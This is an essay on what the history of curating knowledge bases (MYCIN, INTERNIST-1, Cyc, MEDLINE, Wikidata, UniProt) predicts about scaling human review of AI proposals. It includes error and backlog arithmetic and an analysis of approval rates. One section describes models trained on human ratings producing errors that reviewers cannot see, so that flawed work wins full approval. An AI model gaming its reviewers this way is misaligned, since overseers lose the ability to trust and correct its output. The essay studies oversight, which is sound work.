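# What the history of expert-system knowledge engineering predicts about scaling human review of AI proposals

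## Knowledge bases, machine proposals and the ways people review them

A knowledge base stores facts and rules in a form that a program can use. Since the 1970s people have built knowledge bases for medicine, biology, everyday common sense and general reference, and in every case somebody had to decide what went in. At first the people who decided also wrote the entries. Later, programs began to suggest entries, here called proposals, and people accepted, altered or rejected them.

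Researchers in AI safety now face a larger version of the same job. They use the term "scalable oversight" for methods meant to let people, often with help from AI, supervise AI work that they could not check unaided. Some of these methods still rely on a person to approve or reject a machine's proposals. The older projects left records of how much people managed to read and how much effort it took.

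### One rule in MYCIN

MYCIN, which researchers at Stanford began in the early 1970s, advised physicians on which bacteria were probably causing an infection and which drugs to give. It was an expert system, a program that reasons from a knowledge base to give advice in a specialist field. *The Context of the MYCIN Experiments*, a chapter by its developers, divides such a program into the knowledge base and an inference engine, the code that applies the knowledge to a case. Most of MYCIN's knowledge consisted of if-then rules, which grew to about 500, according to van Melle's *The Structure of the MYCIN System*.

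RULE036 is a typical MYCIN rule. If an organism is Gram-negative (the result of a standard laboratory stain), is rod-shaped and lives without oxygen, there is suggestive evidence, of strength 0.6, that it is a Bacteroides. The 0.6 is a certainty factor, a number between −1 and 1 for how far the evidence supports the conclusion. MYCIN stored the rule as code, with clauses such as (SAME CNTXT MORPH ROD), and used fixed patterns to translate the code into English. To identify an organism, the inference engine retrieved every rule about identity, tested the conditions, and prompted the physician for any fact it could not infer.

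A knowledge base needs an agreed vocabulary. For MYCIN, somebody had to decide that organisms have a stain, a shape and a response to oxygen, and which values each of these can take. *A Translation Approach to Portable Ontology Specifications* (Gruber, 1993) gives the standard definition of an ontology as "an explicit specification of a conceptualization". In practice, this means a controlled list of concepts with definitions and logical relations between them. A program can check rules against an ontology. EMYCIN, a tool developed from MYCIN for building similar systems, checked rules for misspelled terms and illegal values, and reported those that contradicted or duplicated one another. The expert still had to judge whether a rule was medically sound.

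Knowledge engineering is the work of getting expertise into a knowledge base and keeping it correct. Most physicians did not write code, so a knowledge engineer usually worked as an intermediary between the expert and the program. Another chapter by the MYCIN team, *Knowledge Engineering*, reproduces a 1974 session in which a user adds a rule. The user typed the conditions in plain English (a Gram-negative rod, anaerobic, isolated from the blood, with the gut as the suspected point of entry), then the conclusion, Bacteroides, and a certainty of 9 out of 10. The program translated the rule into code, translated the code back into English and printed the result, followed by the question "Okay? (YES or NO)". The printed version split "gram negative rod" into one clause about the stain and another about the shape.

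The new rule repeats the three conditions of RULE036 and adds two more, which raise the certainty from 0.6 to 0.9. The developers had assumed that experts could write rules without consulting the rest of the knowledge base, but found that some experts needed to see similar rules before they could choose a certainty.

The person who answered YES had just written the rule, and the answer confirmed only that the program had translated it correctly. It was not an early case of a person approving a machine's proposal. The knowledge engineer and the expert tested the rule's medical content afterward. The engineer reran old cases to see whether the advice had become worse, and took any problems back to the expert. The expert then tried new cases until problems turned up. The developers thought this loop simple and effective, but they also counted the time it took among the key problems in building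 an expert system.

### From entries people wrote to entries machines suggested

Two other projects of the period, INTERNIST-1 and Cyc, belong with MYCIN. *INTERNIST-1, An Experimental Computer-Based Diagnostic Consultant for General Internal Medicine* (Miller, Pople and Myers, 1982) describes a diagnostic program for the whole of internal medicine. A physician and a series of medical students wrote its disease descriptions at the University of Pittsburgh in the 1970s. Cyc, an attempt to write down everyday common sense, began in 1984, and *CYC* (Lenat, 1995) reported about a million assertions that people had entered by hand. These projects are good evidence of how much work it takes to write and check knowledge, but at best indirect evidence of how well people judge a machine's suggestions.

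Direct evidence begins in 2002. That year, according to its *MEDLINE 2022 Initiative* (2021), the US National Library of Medicine began giving software-generated suggestions to the indexers of MEDLINE, its database of biomedical articles. Indexers attach subject headings from a controlled vocabulary to each article so that searchers can find it. Wikidata, a public knowledge base that volunteers and their programs edit, opened in late 2012 with no content and, according to *Wikidata: The Making Of* (2023), almost no community.

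The work human experts do to select, check and correct entries is usually called curation. The term covers at least four arrangements, which fail in different ways.

### Four kinds of review

With approval before entry, a person approves each item before it is added, so the knowledge base can grow no faster than people can read. MEDLINE worked this way in the years after 2002, when software produced a list of headings and the indexer picked from it.

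People can instead review entries after they go live. According to a 2024 talk by the National Library of Medicine, software now indexes MEDLINE articles within 24 hours, and people check a subset of them, generally within the next two weeks. Wikidata's volunteer patrollers also review edits that are already live. Users get entries sooner this way, but they are also exposed to any errors until someone catches them.

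When there is too much to read, reviewers take samples or selected classes. Staff at the National Library of Medicine look at articles on genes and proteins, clinical trials and known cases of ambiguity, and they also read random sets. Reading classes where mistakes are common or serious lets reviewers remove those mistakes. Reading a random set removes very few, but unlike a selected class, it lets reviewers estimate how many mistakes are in everything that nobody read.

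The remaining method is to correct errors after a complaint. *Characterizing curation* recounts that articles mentioning "red flags" automatically received the heading "Emblems and Insignia" until medical librarians wrote in and the library put a stop to it. One such complaint can prevent the same error in every later record with that phrase, but it depends on a user noticing the mistake, by which time any harm to that user's search has already been done.

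The four ways of reviewing can be used together, as they have been at MEDLINE. They also overlap somewhat, since reviewers can check samples or selected classes of items before or after entry. Usually, though, what matters is whether an unreviewed item is entered or has to wait.

### The arithmetic of errors and backlog

Suppose machines make A proposals a year and a share e of them are wrong. Reviewers look at a share c of the proposals (the coverage) and catch a share d of the wrong ones they look at (the detection rate). Reviewers stop a wrong proposal only if they look at it and recognize that it is wrong, which happens with probability c·d.

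If unreviewed items go in, the errors entering the knowledge base each year are

A·e·(1 − c·d).

If unreviewed items wait, the only errors that enter are those that a reviewer saw and missed,

c·A·e·(1 − d),

and the backlog grows by (1 − c)·A items a year.

Suppose a project receives 1,000,000 proposals in a year (A), of which 2% are wrong (e). Reviewers read 30% of the proposals (c) and catch 60% of the errors they see (d). The 30% is close to the National Library of Medicine's 2024 expectation that people would curate roughly a third of its automatically indexed articles, and the other values are invented. Of the 20,000 wrong proposals, reviewers see 6,000, catch 3,600 and let 2,400 through. The other 14,000 go unreviewed. The project therefore takes in 16,400 errors if it admits unreviewed proposals. Holding them back reduces that to 2,400 but adds 700,000 proposals to the backlog, 686,000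 of them correct. At the same pace, reviewers would need more than two additional years to clear that one year's backlog.

Changing the two review figures shows what each is worth, with A and e as before:

| Coverage | Detection rate | Errors if unreviewed items enter | Errors if they wait | Added backlog |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 30% | 60% | 16,400 | 2,400 | 700,000 |
| 30% | 100% | 14,000 | 0 | 700,000 |
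| 100% | 60% | 8,000 | 8,000 | 0 |
| 60% | 30% | 16,400 | 8,400 | 400,000 |
| 100% | 0% | 20,000 | 20,000 | 0 |

When unreviewed proposals enter the knowledge base automatically, reviewers who check 30% of proposals and make no mistakes still leave 14,000 errors. More accurate review would not catch these errors because they are all in proposals that nobody checked.

In the row with 60% coverage and 30% detection, reviewers read twice as many proposals but catch half the share of errors in them. If unreviewed items enter anyway, this faster reviewing doesn't change the error count. If unreviewed items wait, errors rise from 2,400 to 8,400, while the backlog, which a manager sees every morning, falls by 300,000. The bottom row shows that rubber-stamping, or approving proposals without judging them, clears the backlog entirely. A project that holds items back therefore puts its reviewers under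 pressure to stop reviewing, and its most visible statistic improves when they do.

Growth in volume hurts both policies more. If the number of proposals rises tenfold and the same staff review with the same care, coverage drops to 3%. The project that admits unreviewed items then accepts 196,400 errors a year, about 98% of all the errors in the proposals. The project that holds unreviewed items back still accepts only 2,400, but its queue grows by 9.7 million items a year.

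The detection rate can also drift even if staff and volume stay the same. One cause is reviewer fatigue, in which people review less carefully or more slowly as the load or repetition grows. Another is automation bias, the tendency to follow a machine's suggestion even when other evidence shows that it is wrong. Well-rested reviewers can have this bias too.

These formulas assume that reviewers pick items without regard to whether they are wrong, but reviewers often do better than that. In February 2016, Wikidata received about 80,000 human and 200,000 automated edits a day. *Building automated vandalism detection tools for Wikidata* (2017) showed that a classifier could cut the edits that need review by up to 98% and still flag 89% of the vandalism, which would leave patrollers with about 5,600 edits a day. With such a filter, c in the error formulas is the share of wrong items that reach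 a reviewer, here 89%, while the backlog still depends on the share of all items that do, here 2%. If a filter sent reviewers 89% of the wrong proposals in the hypothetical case, and they had the same 60% detection rate, errors under open admission would fall from 16,400 to 9,320. However, a filter designed to catch deliberate damage may do much worse on honest, plausible mistakes.

The formulas leave out good proposals that reviewers wrongly reject. They also leave out the machine's omissions, since e counts only what the machine proposed. Omissions matter in practice. *Automated indexing in MEDLINE and the Medical Text Indexer (MTI), 2000–2025* (Giustini, Amar-Zifkin and colleagues, 2026), a review of 64 publications, found that MEDLINE curators also supply concepts that the software missed.

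### Why an approval rate settles little

Projects often publish the share of reviewed proposals that people accepted, but a high share doesn't show whether the machines are good or the reviewers are lazy. If reviewers reject nothing that is right, the approval rate equals 1 − e·d, where e is the share of proposals that are wrong and d is the share of those that reviewers catch. In the hypothetical case it is 98.8%. Perfect reviewers would have approved 98% and rubber-stampers 100%, a difference of only two percentage points. The rate would also be 98.8% if 1.2% of proposals were wrong and reviewers caught them all, or if 12% were wrong and reviewers caught a tenth of them. Among the 300,000 proposals that people reviewed, no errors would get through in the first case and 32,400 would in the second.

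A low acceptance rate is no easier to interpret. Between 2007 and 2010 the precision of MEDLINE's suggestions, the share of suggested headings that were correct, was about 30%. *The road from manual to automatic semantic indexing of biomedical literature* attributes this to the developers' decision to make the lists long so that indexers could pick and choose. An indexer who rejected most of a list was therefore using it as intended, and was not necessarily strict. The long lists also led indexers to second-guess themselves and take longer over each article.

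It is also possible that nobody looked at the proposals. Wikidata marks edits as "patrolled", but it does so automatically for edits by bots, administrators and trusted users. These made up 97.3% of edits, according to *Consider injecting only non-autopatrolled edits of Wikidata to recent changes*, a request on Wikimedia's task tracker, Phabricator. In a 2026 discussion below the request, a developer randomly sampled 998 Wikidata edits from the English Wikipedia's recent-changes feed. Of these, 963 had been marked automatically, 17 had been marked by a person and 18 had no mark. Counting every mark as an approval would give an approval rate of 98%, although people had judged fewer than 2% of the edits.

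To separate e from d, a project needs a second measurement. For example, it can mix known mistakes, called seeded errors, into the real proposals and count how many the reviewers catch. If they catch 300 out of 500, and the seeded errors are about as hard to spot as the real ones, the detection rate is near 60%. An approval rate of 98.8% then implies that about 2% of the machine's proposals were wrong.

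## Four views of what the records predict, and where they part

Seeded errors measure how well reviewers are doing now but don't predict how well they will do when machines propose ten times as much. The best evidence for that is the record of earlier projects, which supports at least four different forecasts.

A little more arithmetic shows what the forecasts disagree about. If reviewers have H hours a year and spend t hours on each proposal, their coverage of the A proposals that arrive is

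c = H/(t·A),

up to a limit of 100%. Coverage therefore falls as A grows, unless the project finds more hours, spends less time on each proposal or decides that nobody needs to read some of them. The open question is whether a project can do any of these without letting more errors through.

### Review becomes the bottleneck and then lapses

The word "bottleneck" comes from the builders of expert systems. Feigenbaum (1977), in *The Art of Artificial Intelligence*, listed acquiring experts' knowledge, representing it and using it among the important problems in designing such systems. By 1980 he was calling acquisition a bottleneck, and the field came to speak of the knowledge-acquisition bottleneck. The term meant that a program could do only as much as somebody had managed to get out of an expert and into its rules.

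A machine that writes the entries removes that bottleneck, but somebody still has to check them. *Some Simple Economics of AGI* (Catalini, Hui and Wu, 2026) treats checking as the limit on growth in an economy of AI agents. In its model, the cost of automating a task falls exponentially as computing power and recorded knowledge accumulate, but the cost of verifying the result can fall much less because it depends on human time and experience.

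Suppose an entry costs $10 to produce and $10 to check, so checking is half the total cost. If the production cost falls to 10 cents, checking becomes 99% of the total. A manager who wants further savings then has to find almost all of them in checking.

Biologists had described a similar problem before AI agents existed. *Canto*, a paper from the team behind PomBase, the fission yeast database, warns that the growing number of papers could exceed what database staff can handle. Each paper also contains more information, and more complex information, than it used to, so t rises along with A. *Metabolic networks of the Nicotiana genus in the spotlight*, which covers databases for tobacco and its relatives, notes that curated data make up a shrinking share of what researchers publish. It also reports that manually curated databases contain far fewer errors than those that rely on automated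 text mining, so the shrinking share is the more reliable one.

The last step, from a shortage of review to its collapse, is a reconstruction, because Feigenbaum was writing about getting knowledge into expert systems and the biologists about staff who extract facts from papers themselves. In this reconstruction, everyone can see the queue growing but nobody has counted the errors, so eventually managers exempt whole classes of proposals from review, or reviewers approve proposals faster than they can judge them.

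A shortage doesn't have to end this way, since a project can refuse proposals or make its users wait. Catalini and colleagues themselves hope that verification can grow alongside the power of AI agents, if people invest in making the agents' work easier to inspect and in building trustworthy data to check it against.

### Review scales when people arrange the work for it

Paul Compton, a computer scientist at the University of New South Wales, has spent about thirty years on ripple-down rules, a method in which an expert builds a system by correcting it while it is in use. According to the summary on *Paul Compton's home page*, a correction must not degrade what the system could already do, and corrections should not get harder to make as the system grows.

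The paper *Ripple down rules* describes how the method worked in a pathology laboratory, where a program called PEIRS interpreted test results. Building PEIRS became the "minor daily task for the expert of correcting wrong interpretations". The program used each piece of knowledge only in the context in which the expert had supplied it, which is meant to keep a new correction from disturbing cases it already handled properly. PEIRS grew to about 2,000 rules.

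If the method works as described, a correction takes the same time however large the knowledge base becomes. Reviewing could still take a lot of time, because an expert can correct a wrong interpretation only after somebody has noticed it, and noticing takes more hours when the laboratory issues more reports.

Other defenders of human review argue that most of the incoming material doesn't need careful reading. Expert curators maintain Swiss-Prot, a section of the protein database UniProt. In *On expert curation and scalability*, Poux, Arighi and colleagues (2017) respond to the criticism that curators cannot keep up with more than a million new papers a year. They estimate that at most 2–3% of those papers contain anything Swiss-Prot needs. The rest are out of scope, weakly supported or repetitive. For example, when curators revised the entry for one human enzyme, they used 15 of the 285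 papers indexed on it, according to *The UniProtKB guide to the human proteome*.

If 2% of papers are relevant and the literature doubles, the number of relevant papers doubles too, so the small percentage does not by itself show that curation scales. Poux and colleagues give two better reasons to think it does. First, a new paper often repeats the findings of older ones, so curators who read it can skip the others. Second, some fields are not growing. Poux and colleagues cite a PomBase article which found that the number of papers on fission yeast had been stable for years and that curating them was sustainable. That finding is more optimistic than the warning in *Canto*, which came from the same database.

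The Swiss-Prot team also acknowledges that, while it keeps up for the organisms it concentrates on, it covers less than half of the relevant literature and lacks the staff to cover organisms that only small research communities study. The team believes that a reasonable increase in funding would let it handle the vast majority of relevant papers. Someone who expects a bottleneck could cite these facts as evidence of one.

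PomBase found a way to increase H. Researchers use the tool described in *Canto* to enter findings from their own papers, which they know better than the database's staff do. Each new paper brings a potential curator, so capacity can grow with the number of papers. This doesn't carry over to machine proposals, which have no human author to curate them.

Compton and the UniProt team each argued from their own systems, and Poux and colleagues state that their analysis applies only to UniProt. The general claim that people can review any volume of machine proposals if someone organizes the work properly is a reconstruction from these arguments. Swiss-Prot supports it only indirectly, because curators there mostly write entries from papers and use software to find and rank those papers.

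### Machines do the routine checking and people handle exceptions

When Cyc began in 1984, Lenat thought that programs needed knowledge to understand text but could not learn that knowledge from text they did not understand. To tell which kind of pen is meant in "The box is in the pen", a reader has to know roughly how big boxes and pens are. Nobody writes such things down, so a program could not pick them up by reading. Lenat concluded that people would have to enter about a million pieces of common sense by hand, and that from the mid-1990s the program could then collect more by reading and by machine learning.

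In 1995, with the million entered, he wrote that Cyc was "moving toward the transition point" and that he had very high hopes for the next ten years. People would still have had to do some checking. In one proposed application, Cyc would draft a caption for each email, and the user would verify it and edit it if necessary. In another, Cyc would work out what the columns of an unfamiliar database meant, and might ask the user to confirm or disambiguate its interpretation.

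The transition did not happen as Lenat forecast. *Obituary for Cyc* (Liu, 2025) calls the project a failure because the breakthrough he repeatedly predicted never came, even after Cyc grew to about 30 million assertions. The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus, who worked with Lenat on his last paper, considers Cyc neither a success nor a failure and points out that the company behind it was still in business after 40 years. Lenat was wrong about the method as well as the date, since large language models have learned to handle sentences like the one about the pen from text alone, without a hand-written foundation.

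This history is a warning against planning a handover around a forecast of what machines will soon do. It provides little evidence about whether a handover works once the machine is good enough, because Cyc never reached that stage.

The National Library of Medicine did hand indexing over to software. In 2021, it argued for automating MEDLINE on the grounds that software could keep up with the volume of published research. People would move to work where their judgment was more useful: improving the software, checking its quality and curating information on genes and chemicals, which are among the things users search for most. At first, people scanned every record the automated system indexed, but the library narrowed this to selected sets so that curation could scale, and on this reasoning the share of records that people check is meant to fall.

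Review then depends on sending people the right cases. The library chose its classes in advance. *Knowledge based systems that have some idea of their limits*, a paper from the ripple-down rules tradition, aims instead for a program that detects when a case is beyond its competence and flags it for human help. A program that performs well would only occasionally warn that somebody should check its output.

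Such warnings help only if they go off when the program is wrong. In the hypothetical project with 20,000 wrong proposals a year, suppose that warnings send a fifth of those proposals to reviewers, who catch 60% of the errors they see. Then 17,600 errors get in, compared with 16,400 if the reviewers instead read a random 30% of all proposals. The warnings might still be worth having, because reviewers may have far less to read, but the project would be wrong to assume that people were handling its hard cases.

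This view is a reconstruction from two sources, and no single author states all of it. The idea of a transition comes from Lenat, and the working division of labor comes from the library. The general rule drawn from them is that machines should take over routine checking while people keep the exceptions.

### The old records are a poor guide

It is also possible that none of this history applies to current AI. The argument, again a reconstruction, is that earlier machines differed from current AI in three ways that matter to a reviewer: their proposals were poor, the proposals were not aimed at winning approval, and the machines could not help anyone check their work.

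The first difference is well documented. *Can we replace curation with information extraction software?* concluded that programs for extracting facts from papers were not accurate or comprehensive enough to replace curators. *The UniProtKB guide to the human proteome* defended expert curation partly by arguing that most papers contain complex knowledge that text mining and machine learning cannot capture, an argument that no longer holds once machines can capture it.

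Old software could make reviewers more efficient, but it could not read a proposal, find the weak point and explain it to the reviewer, as a language model can. *Can we replace curation with information extraction software?* reports that one extraction tool made curators 2.5 times as efficient at dictyBase, a slime mold database, and 10 times as efficient at TAIR, a database for the plant *Arabidopsis*. The paper is cautious about these figures because the tools had limited accuracy and nobody had done a full cost-benefit analysis.

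The difference with the least precedent is that developers now commonly train language models on human ratings. This rewards whatever the raters approve of, which includes both good work and work whose faults they cannot see. The software that suggested MEDLINE headings had no way to predict which suggestions a tired indexer would accept.

These differences can push in opposite directions. Take the hypothetical project again, with 1,000,000 proposals a year, and let people review all of them and reject nothing that is right. The figures are invented:

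| Situation | Wrong proposals | Caught | Errors that enter | Approval rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Old software, unaided reviewers | 20,000 | 12,000 | 8,000 | 98.8% |
| Same proposals, AI help raises detection to 90% | 20,000 | 18,000 | 2,000 | 98.2% |
| Training removes the errors reviewers can see | 8,000 | 0 | 8,000 | 100% |
| Training replaces them with errors reviewers cannot see | 20,000 | 0 | 20,000 | 100% |

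With AI help, reviewers let through a quarter as many errors as before. This is the best outcome in the table, and it has the lowest approval rate. If training removes only the visible errors, as many errors get through as under the old system, but the reviewers no longer contribute anything. If training replaces visible errors with hidden ones, the number rises to 20,000 and reviewers approve every proposal.

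Seeded errors might not expose the problem. If a project seeds the kinds of mistakes that the old software made, its reviewers may keep catching 60% of the seeded errors while missing every real one.

### Six questions that divide the views

One question is whether reviewing capacity grows with the volume of proposals. If proposals multiply but people make no more decisions each year, the record supports those who expect a bottleneck. If decisions keep pace, or if a smaller share of proposals needs careful reading as the total grows, it supports Compton and the UniProt team. More decisions count as more capacity only if reviewers still catch errors at the same rate.

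A second question is what a project loses when it withdraws human review. Those who want machines to do the routine work need to show that errors in unreviewed work stay about as rare as under human review, or that the time saved prevents worse errors elsewhere. This evidence has to come from random samples, and some losses could take years to appear. Poux and colleagues note that developers use expert-curated entries to build text-mining software, and that automatic annotation of less-studied proteins relies on them. A project that stops producing such entries may run short of the material that made its automation possible.

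Seeding errors at different rates is the most direct test of whether reviewers keep judging when most proposals are right. If reviewers catch the same share when one proposal in a thousand is wrong as when one in ten is, fatigue and automation bias are minor problems and full review remains worthwhile. If the share falls steeply as errors become rarer, reviewers will get worse as the machines improve, and adding staff will not help much. Sending people only the exceptions might help, because a good filter gives them a queue in which errors are common enough to keep them alert.

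Compton's case also requires that people can judge one change by itself. If a reviewer has to compare each new rule with every existing one, a knowledge base of N rules takes about N²/2 comparisons to build, or some 500,000 for 1,000 rules and 2 million for 2,000. Lenat described builders of expert systems adjusting certainty factors in the fourth or fifth decimal place so that one rule would slightly override another, a practice that became unmanageable when dozens of people were making up numbers. Nobody could have judged such a number without knowing the competing rule. Records that show a constant time per change as a system grows, with few later repairs, would support Compton's case. A rising time per change would mean that review becomes a worse bottleneck even when the number of proposals does not increase.

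People might also review rules or samples instead of single items. One decision about a rule can settle thousands of entries, which would break the link between A and the hours of work, but one careless approval can spoil just as many. The risk depends on whether reviewers can foresee a rule's bad effects before it runs or learn of them only from the damage. Sampling can reveal a bad batch, but it protects users only if the project then withdraws or repairs the batch. Projects that do so at scale would support the optimists about arrangement. If projects measure error rates and admit the bad batches anyway, their sampling is part of the lapse.

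The other answers are useful only to the extent that the pattern carries over to AI, which is the last question. Compton offers some reason to think that old methods can still work with newer systems. His group used ripple-down rules to correct another system's errors, first on duplicate invoices and later on credit risk. The other system's answer stands unless an expert's rule overrides it, and that system can be a product of machine learning. However, experts can write such a rule only for a mistake they have recognized, so this work does not address hidden errors. Evidence on those has to come from places where people already review large amounts of AI work. Finding overloaded reviewers and unread approvals there would make the old records look like a fair guide. Predictions based on them would be too pessimistic if AI help lets reviewers catch more of the errors that matter, and too optimistic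 if neither the reviewers nor their AI helpers can see the errors that remain.

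## What it cost people to enter and check knowledge in Cyc and INTERNIST-1

How much people can review depends partly on t, the time a person spends on one item. Cyc and INTERNIST-1 suggest very different values for t. Cyc's staff wrote down common knowledge that nobody needs to look up, while the physicians behind INTERNIST-1 accepted a claim about a disease only if they could find it in published research. In both projects people wrote most of the entries themselves, so the estimates below include writing time as well as checking time and overstate how long review alone would take.

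### How Cyc's staff wrote an assertion

Common sense is hard to collect because people rarely state it. According to *Getting from Generative AI to Trustworthy AI* (Lenat and Marcus, 2023), Cyc's staff, known as ontologists, looked for it in random pieces of text, at places where the writer had relied on the reader to resolve an ambiguity. In one example, somebody leads a horse into a barn "while its head was still wet". Readers know that "its" refers to the horse, and that it would refer to the barn if the sentence mentioned a wet roof instead. An ontologist would note that horses have heads, barns have roofs and barns do not have heads.

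The ontologist then made each fact as general as possible while keeping it true in ordinary cases, so "horses have heads" became "animals have heads". The same sentence also yielded the assertions that a horse has only one head, keeps it for life and does not share it with another horse. The ontologist wrote each of these in CycL, Cyc's logical language.

A program helped ontologists generalize what they entered. If an ontologist noted that different horses don't share a leg, the program offered broader categories, from "horse" up to "physical object" and from "leg" up to "physical part". The ontologist had to decide where to stop. Different physical objects don't share physical parts, but a rule that went beyond parts would have been wrong, because many objects share an owner or a country of origin.

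Before an assertion went into Cyc, someone checked by hand that it was usually true, general enough and in the right context. Cyc needed contexts because almost every assertion has exceptions. One of Lenat's examples, that you can usually see people's noses but not their hearts, is false during heart surgery. Another program showed the ontologist any existing assertions that seemed to contradict the new one. Often both were true in different contexts, such as different years, and the ontologist put each in its own context. The program could not catch a wrong assertion that conflicted with nothing already in Cyc.

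### Twelve minutes, then eight

In 1995 Lenat estimated that Cyc had taken 100 person-years, for about a million handwritten axioms. At 2,000 working hours a year, that is 200,000 hours, or 12 minutes per axiom. *Obituary for Cyc* gives later totals of 2,000 person-years, $200 million and about 30 million assertions, or 8 minutes and $6.70 per assertion. Lenat and Marcus also give the 2,000 person-year figure.

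These figures imply that the time spent per assertion fell by a third, from 12 minutes to 8, but the counts are too loose to establish that it fell at all. *Douglas B. Lenat*, an obituary, credits the project with more than 25 million rules for a similar effort, which would be up to 9.6 minutes each. The million axioms of 1995 were only those that people had written, and Cyc had inferred and stored millions more. If the later 30 million includes many inferred or imported entries, the handwritten ones took longer than 8 minutes each. At the old rate of 12 minutes, people could write 20 million assertions in 4 million hours. So if more than a third of the 30 million were not written by hand, writing each assertion by hand had become slower. Lenat and Marcus describe "tens of millions" of assertions as hand-authored, which could mean 20 million or 30 million.

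The hours are uncertain too. Lenat and Marcus call Cyc a 50-person project that lasted four decades, which is exactly 2,000 person-years. The total therefore seems to include the people who built Cyc's reasoning software, which had more than 1,100 specialized modules by 2023. Leaving them out would lower the time per assertion.

Lenat thought the exact number of assertions was a "red herring". Cyc covered about a thousand occupations. Its staff had written one assertion that occupations are mostly separate, plus a thousand of the form "Surgeons are doctors". Together, these made another million rules, such as "Surgeons are rarely masons", unnecessary. At 12 minutes each, the thousand-odd assertions took about 200 hours. If a program had written out the million rules as well, the average time per assertion would have fallen below one second without adding any knowledge to Cyc. In any knowledge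 base, a fall in the average time per entry after machines start to contribute may likewise not mean that people are adding knowledge faster.

When the company behind Cyc experimented with larger teams, total output generally fell. Lenat and Marcus attributed this to a loss of coherence and longer reporting chains, among other things. Over four decades, the project averaged about 750,000 assertions a year. At its February 2016 rate, Wikidata received that many edits in less than three days. This only partly supports the view that review becomes a bottleneck, because Cyc's ontologists were building one connected body of knowledge and had to agree on how to express it. Reviewers who judge unrelated proposals have less to coordinate, so a larger team of them might well get more done.

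### What machines added to Cyc

Lenat had expected machines to take over much of the work of collecting knowledge from the mid-1990s. By 2023 games and language-understanding software had sped up the work, but Lenat and Marcus report that people still checked every axiom by hand before it entered Cyc. Machine proposals could therefore save people time on writing axioms, but not on checking them. It is hard to judge how well the checking worked, because "hand-checked" means that people reviewed every axiom but does not indicate what share of the errors they caught.

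People checked Cyc's premises but did not have to approve the conclusions it drew from them, and Lenat and Marcus write that a single step of reasoning could generate tens of billions of these. They also warn that logic can lead to error if a chain is very long and each step is just usually true. Suppose each premise holds in 99% of cases and the exceptions are independent. A conclusion that needs ten premises then holds about 90% of the time, and one that needs a hundred holds about 37% of the time. Cyc often produced arguments a hundred steps long. It also weighed arguments for and against a conclusion, which would catch some of the bad ones. Still, carefully approving every premise does not amount to approving what follows from them.

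### Making a disease profile

INTERNIST-1 and its successor, Quick Medical Reference (QMR), shared a knowledge base of disease profiles. Each profile lists the findings that occur in a disease: symptoms, signs on examination, laboratory results and facts from the patient's history. Jack Myers, a former chairman of medicine at the University of Pittsburgh, led the medical work. Randolph Miller joined as a medical student in 1973 and later managed the project's maintenance. *A History of the INTERNIST-1 and Quick Medical Reference (QMR) Computer-Assisted Diagnosis* (Miller, 2010) describes how the team made a profile.

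A contributor, usually a senior medical student, a resident or a faculty member, picked a disease the knowledge base did not yet cover. After reading textbooks for an overview, the contributor selected 50 to 250 journal articles. The reading typically took two to four weeks of full-time work. A finding could go into the profile only if at least two separate groups had reported it from their own patients. Where the literature was inconsistent or thin, the contributor consulted specialists.

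The resulting preliminary profiles had an average of 85 findings, each with two numbers. The "evoking strength" was a rating from 0 to 5 of how strongly the finding suggests the disease. The "frequency" was a rating from 1 to 5 of how often patients with the disease have the finding. In the profile of alcoholic hepatitis, a liver inflammation, jaundice has a frequency of 3 because about half of patients with the disease have it, and an evoking strength of 1 because alcoholic hepatitis is an unusual cause of jaundice. Mallory bodies, a kind of deposit that a pathologist can see in a liver biopsy, also have a frequency of 3, but their evoking strength is 3 because alcoholic hepatitis is their most common cause.

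Contributors calculated frequencies from the published cases, but evoking strengths came mainly from the judgment of Myers and other senior clinicians. These strengths became easier to judge once the knowledge base was about half built, because the team could look up the strength it had given the same finding in other diseases. MYCIN's experts had wanted to see similar rules for much the same reason.

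Myers then led a seminar in which the project's clinicians reviewed the profile. They looked for inconsistent terms, compared the profile with those of similar diseases to find gaps, reconciled conflicting numbers and sent the contributor back to the library when necessary. Many of the suggestions for further reading came from Myers, who had a photographic memory and regularly spent 20 hours a week in the library. The process relied on him, and few projects could hire a reviewer like that. In these seminars, experts reviewed somebody else's draft, which is closer to reviewing machine proposals than most of the work at Cyc was.

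### Two hours per finding

Miller estimated that building and maintaining the knowledge base had taken about 50 person-years. In an earlier summary of QMR, Miller and colleagues reported an average of 85 findings for each of about 600 disorders, or about 51,000 findings in all. At 2,000 working hours a year, that is just under two hours per finding. Each disorder's profile also lists an average of eight associated disorders, and counting those as entries lowers the figure to about 1.8 hours per entry.

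As a rough check, two to four weeks of reading per profile is 80 to 160 hours, or between 56 minutes and 1 hour 53 minutes for each of 85 findings. For 600 profiles, that is 24 to 48 person-years. The upper figure is hard to believe, because it leaves only two person-years for seminars, testing and decades of upkeep. Either most profiles took closer to two weeks than four, or the total of 50 person-years omits some of the volunteers' time. In both cases, most of the two hours per finding went into finding and reading the evidence.

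Reviewing the draft probably took much less time. If six people spent two hours each on a profile, which is a guess, their 12 hours would come to about 8 minutes per finding, the same as the average for a Cyc assertion. Reviewers could work at that speed because the contributor had already read the papers, but they had to trust that the contributor had read them correctly.

In 1988 the project introduced QMR-KAT, a program that made this easier to check. For each finding, it stored the supporting articles, a score for how well each article supported the claim, and the numbers behind the claim, such as 15 of 31 cases. It could average these numbers and suggest a frequency from 1 to 5. The suggestion was a modest machine proposal that the physician could trace to the supporting articles.

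### Seven internists and one disease

Myers's seminar might have produced good profiles only because Myers led it, so the project tested whether physicians elsewhere could do the work. Giuse, Giuse, Miller and colleagues (1993), in *Evaluating Consensus Among Physicians in Medical Knowledge Base Construction*, asked seven internists at seven distant sites to each write a profile of acute perinephric abscess, a collection of pus around the kidney. The internists worked independently, but all used QMR-KAT and received the same 109 articles.

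The same finding appeared in all seven profiles 78.6 times as often as expected by chance. The ratio was 9.8 for findings that six of the seven internists chose and 1.6 for findings that five chose. The internists agreed most reliably on findings that most patients with the disease have. Those whose lists differed from the majority's also tended to rely on different articles, so some of the disagreement probably came from the choice of evidence.

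The ratio of 78.6 is impressive, but it doesn't measure how much of a typical profile all seven internists shared. As a simple model, suppose each internist picks a fraction p of the possible findings at random. The chance that all seven pick a particular finding is p⁷. If p is 0.5, this is 0.8%, and 78.6 times that is 61% of the possible findings. If p is 0.3, the chance is 0.02%, and 78.6 times that is only 1.7%. The study may have calculated chance differently, but however it did so, a large multiple of a very small number can still be small.

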